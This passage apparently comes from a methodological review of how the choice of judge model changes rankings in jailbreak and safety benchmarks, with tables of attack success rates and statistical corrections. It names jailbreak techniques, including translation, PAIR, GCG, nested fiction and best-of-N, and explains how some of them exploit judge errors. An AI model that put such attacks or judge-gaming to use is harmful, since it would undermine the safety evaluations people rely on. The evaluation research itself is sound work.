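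MiniMax had the lowest rate, or tied for it, under every prompt. Zhang calls its position stable, but when Zhang randomly resampled the requests, the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 differed between at least two of the prompts in about half of the draws. The evidence for which model is most vulnerable is therefore stronger than the evidence for which is safest.

The wording mattered most for copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Models that differ mainly in how they handle copyrighted text could therefore easily swap ranks, while a ranking based only on cybercrime requests should be steadier. In a second experiment that also changed the judge model, average tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which prompt gave the right order.

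Rankings changed much less in *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of safety decisions by models that control robots. The researchers scored five models with GPT-5 and rescored them with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.7-Flash. No score changed by more than 1.5 points. Rescoring with Claude left the order unchanged in both parts of the benchmark. Rescoring with Gemini left it unchanged in one part, but in the other it reordered three models whose GPT-5 scores were within 1.9 points of each other. One of them, the benchmark's own model EmbodiSafety-4B, fell from second place to fourth.

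This judging task leaves less room for disagreement than a typical jailbreak test. The judge has a reference answer for each case, and a response with the wrong type of action fails before the judge assesses it. GPT-5's verdicts also closely matched those of human experts on a sample of 400 responses.

Rankings can stay stable even when judges often disagree about individual responses. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark for models that read images and text, used two judges on 12 models. On one part of the benchmark, the average attack success rate was 30.9% if a flag from either judge counted and 13.8% if both had to agree, so the judges agreed on fewer than half of the responses that at least one of them flagged. The same models ranked as most and least vulnerable under each judge alone and under both ways of combining them. Some of the tested models came from the same family as one of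 the judges, and leaving out that judge moved them by at most two places.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, found the same pattern when comparing two test conditions on the same prompts. Four judges gave success rates that differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because they disagreed about whether working code without the harmful part counts as a success. But under all four judges, the same condition had the higher rate and the difference was statistically significant.

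Two benchmarks of other abilities gave similar results. In *ProactBench* (2026), three judges agreed only moderately on individual verdicts, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.46, but their model rankings correlated at 0.64 to 0.89. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), every judge except the weakest, Qwen 2.5 7B, ranked the same model first on a benchmark called MindEval. Rankings on the study's other benchmark were less stable.

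These studies aren't a representative sample. Several of the stable results come from researchers checking their own benchmark or main finding, while Zhang set out to study sensitivity to the judge. Judges can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is correct.

### Attack rankings are less stable

Attacks often change the form of a response more than a change of model does, so a judge's errors can differ more between attacks than between models. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with three evaluators. Besides the search for refusal phrases and the language model with the StrongREJECT rubric, they used a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The average success rates of the attacks over the three models were:

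| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Repeated rephrasing by another model (PAIR) | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Rewriting by the attacked model | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 63% | 7% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
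| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14% | 1% | 15% |

Translation ranks first under two evaluators and last under the third. The classifier gives translation a far higher rate than the rubric does but gives nested fiction a far lower one, so the evaluators differ in more than strictness.

In these results, the choice of evaluator changes which attack ranks first but not the order of the three attacked models. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna is the most vulnerable under every evaluator (87%, 28% and 47%), followed by Qwen3 (74%, 18% and 23%) and Llama 2 (45%, 15% and 10%).

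Attack rankings can also be wrong when the judge's error rate for a single response is the same for every attack. Suppose the judge catches every harmful response and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. One attack makes a single attempt at each request and truly succeeds on 20% of requests, so its reported rate is 20.8%. Another makes 100 attempts at each request and truly succeeds on 5%. If the judge's errors are independent, the judge will wrongly count about 63% of the remaining requests as successes, for a reported rate of about 65%. A fair comparison therefore requires giving each attack the same number of attempts or measuring the judge's error rates per request.

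Some attacks make this worse by selecting for the judge's mistakes. *Best-of-N*, one of the five attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries many versions of a request, each with small random changes, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful, which may be a harmless one that the judge misrated. GCG-REINFORCE goes further and uses the judge's score to guide its search for a better prompt.

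In one setting, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared. But it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. Precision must have been lower for best-of-N than for the other attacks, since multiplying every rate by the same number would have kept the order.

However, the corrected rates don't establish the true order, because multiplying by precision doesn't account for harm the judge missed. An attack whose harmful outputs the judge tends to miss would rank too low.

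Multiplying the reported success rate by precision can also underrate an attack that gets many flagged responses for the same request. Precision is the chance that *one* flagged response is harmful, but a request counts as a success if *any* response is harmful. Suppose best-of-N has a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 20%, and plain requests have a reported rate of 40% and a precision of 60%. Multiplying gives 18% and 24%, so best-of-N comes second. But if best-of-N has ten flagged responses for each apparently successful request, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, assuming the responses are independent. Its corrected rate would then be about 80%, compared with 24% for plain requests with one flagged response each.

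Responses to the same request tend to be similar, so the true figure probably lies between 18% and 80%. For this reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. Having people read them would show which requests the attack actually succeeded on.

### One labelled sample or one for each model

A natural way to correct a ranking is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one human-labelled sample and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to every model. This can't fix a wrong order. Fiedler shows that when two models share a sample, the corrected gap is

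$$\hat\pi_B - \hat\pi_A = \frac{\rho_B - \rho_A}{J}$$

Dividing by $J$ stretches the gap but can't change its direction. In the earlier example, where the true rates are 10% and 20%, the results depend on whose responses people labelled:

| Labelled responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (reported rates) | 22.5% | 20.4% |
| Model A only | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Model B only | 22.4% | 20.0% |
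| Both, corrected separately | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Each shared sample gives a correct rate for the model it came from but a badly wrong rate for the other model. Model A still looks more vulnerable, by a slightly larger gap than before.

The two models in Fiedler's exam-question test were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and an answer key provided the truth. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when the judge was Gemma 4 31B. The shared correction used labels only from Qwen 2.5. The separate correction used PPI++ with half as many labels from each model, so the total number was the same:

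| Subject | True gap | Raw verdicts | Shared sample | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Law | +2.6 | −4.0 (−8.3 to +0.5) | −8.1 (−17.7 to +1.1) | +1.0 (−7.6 to +9.6) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +1.2 (−1.9 to +4.3) | +2.9 (−4.6 to +10.8) | +5.5 (−3.9 to +14.8) |

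In biology, the shared sample made Qwen 2.5 look about 22 points better when it was actually 5 points worse, and the mistake wasn't visible from the interval. Separate samples put the right model first but made its lead look nearly three times its true size. The choice of formula also mattered, because with separate samples the Rogan–Gladen formula gave an interval from −64 to +35 points, which is too wide to be useful.

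Fiedler proposes testing whether models can share a sample by estimating $J$ separately for each model and calculating a confidence interval for the difference, $\Delta J$. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing. In biology, the difference was −0.35, with an interval from −0.51 to −0.19. The test requires labels for both models, so it takes much of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

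Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a shared sample will rank the models correctly. In maths, the difference in $J$ was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.14 to +0.08, but the shared sample still produced a false winner in a near tie. The judge accepted 91.9% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers and 87.8% of Gemma 3's. About three quarters of each model's answers were correct, so this difference alone would put Gemma 3 about 3 points behind.

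The test can also miss larger problems, because two models can have the same $J$ but different sensitivity and specificity. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, $J$ is 0.6 for both systems. Correcting the first system's reported rate of 46% with labels from the second gives (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27%, but the true rate is 50%. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well.

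A judge can also rank two models correctly while grading their answers badly. On the law questions, the other judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. But it rated 72% of Gemma 3's answers as correct when 33% were, and the gap came out right only because it overrated the other model by almost the same amount. On the engineering questions, where the true gap was 1.2 points, it put Gemma 3 ahead by 9.3.
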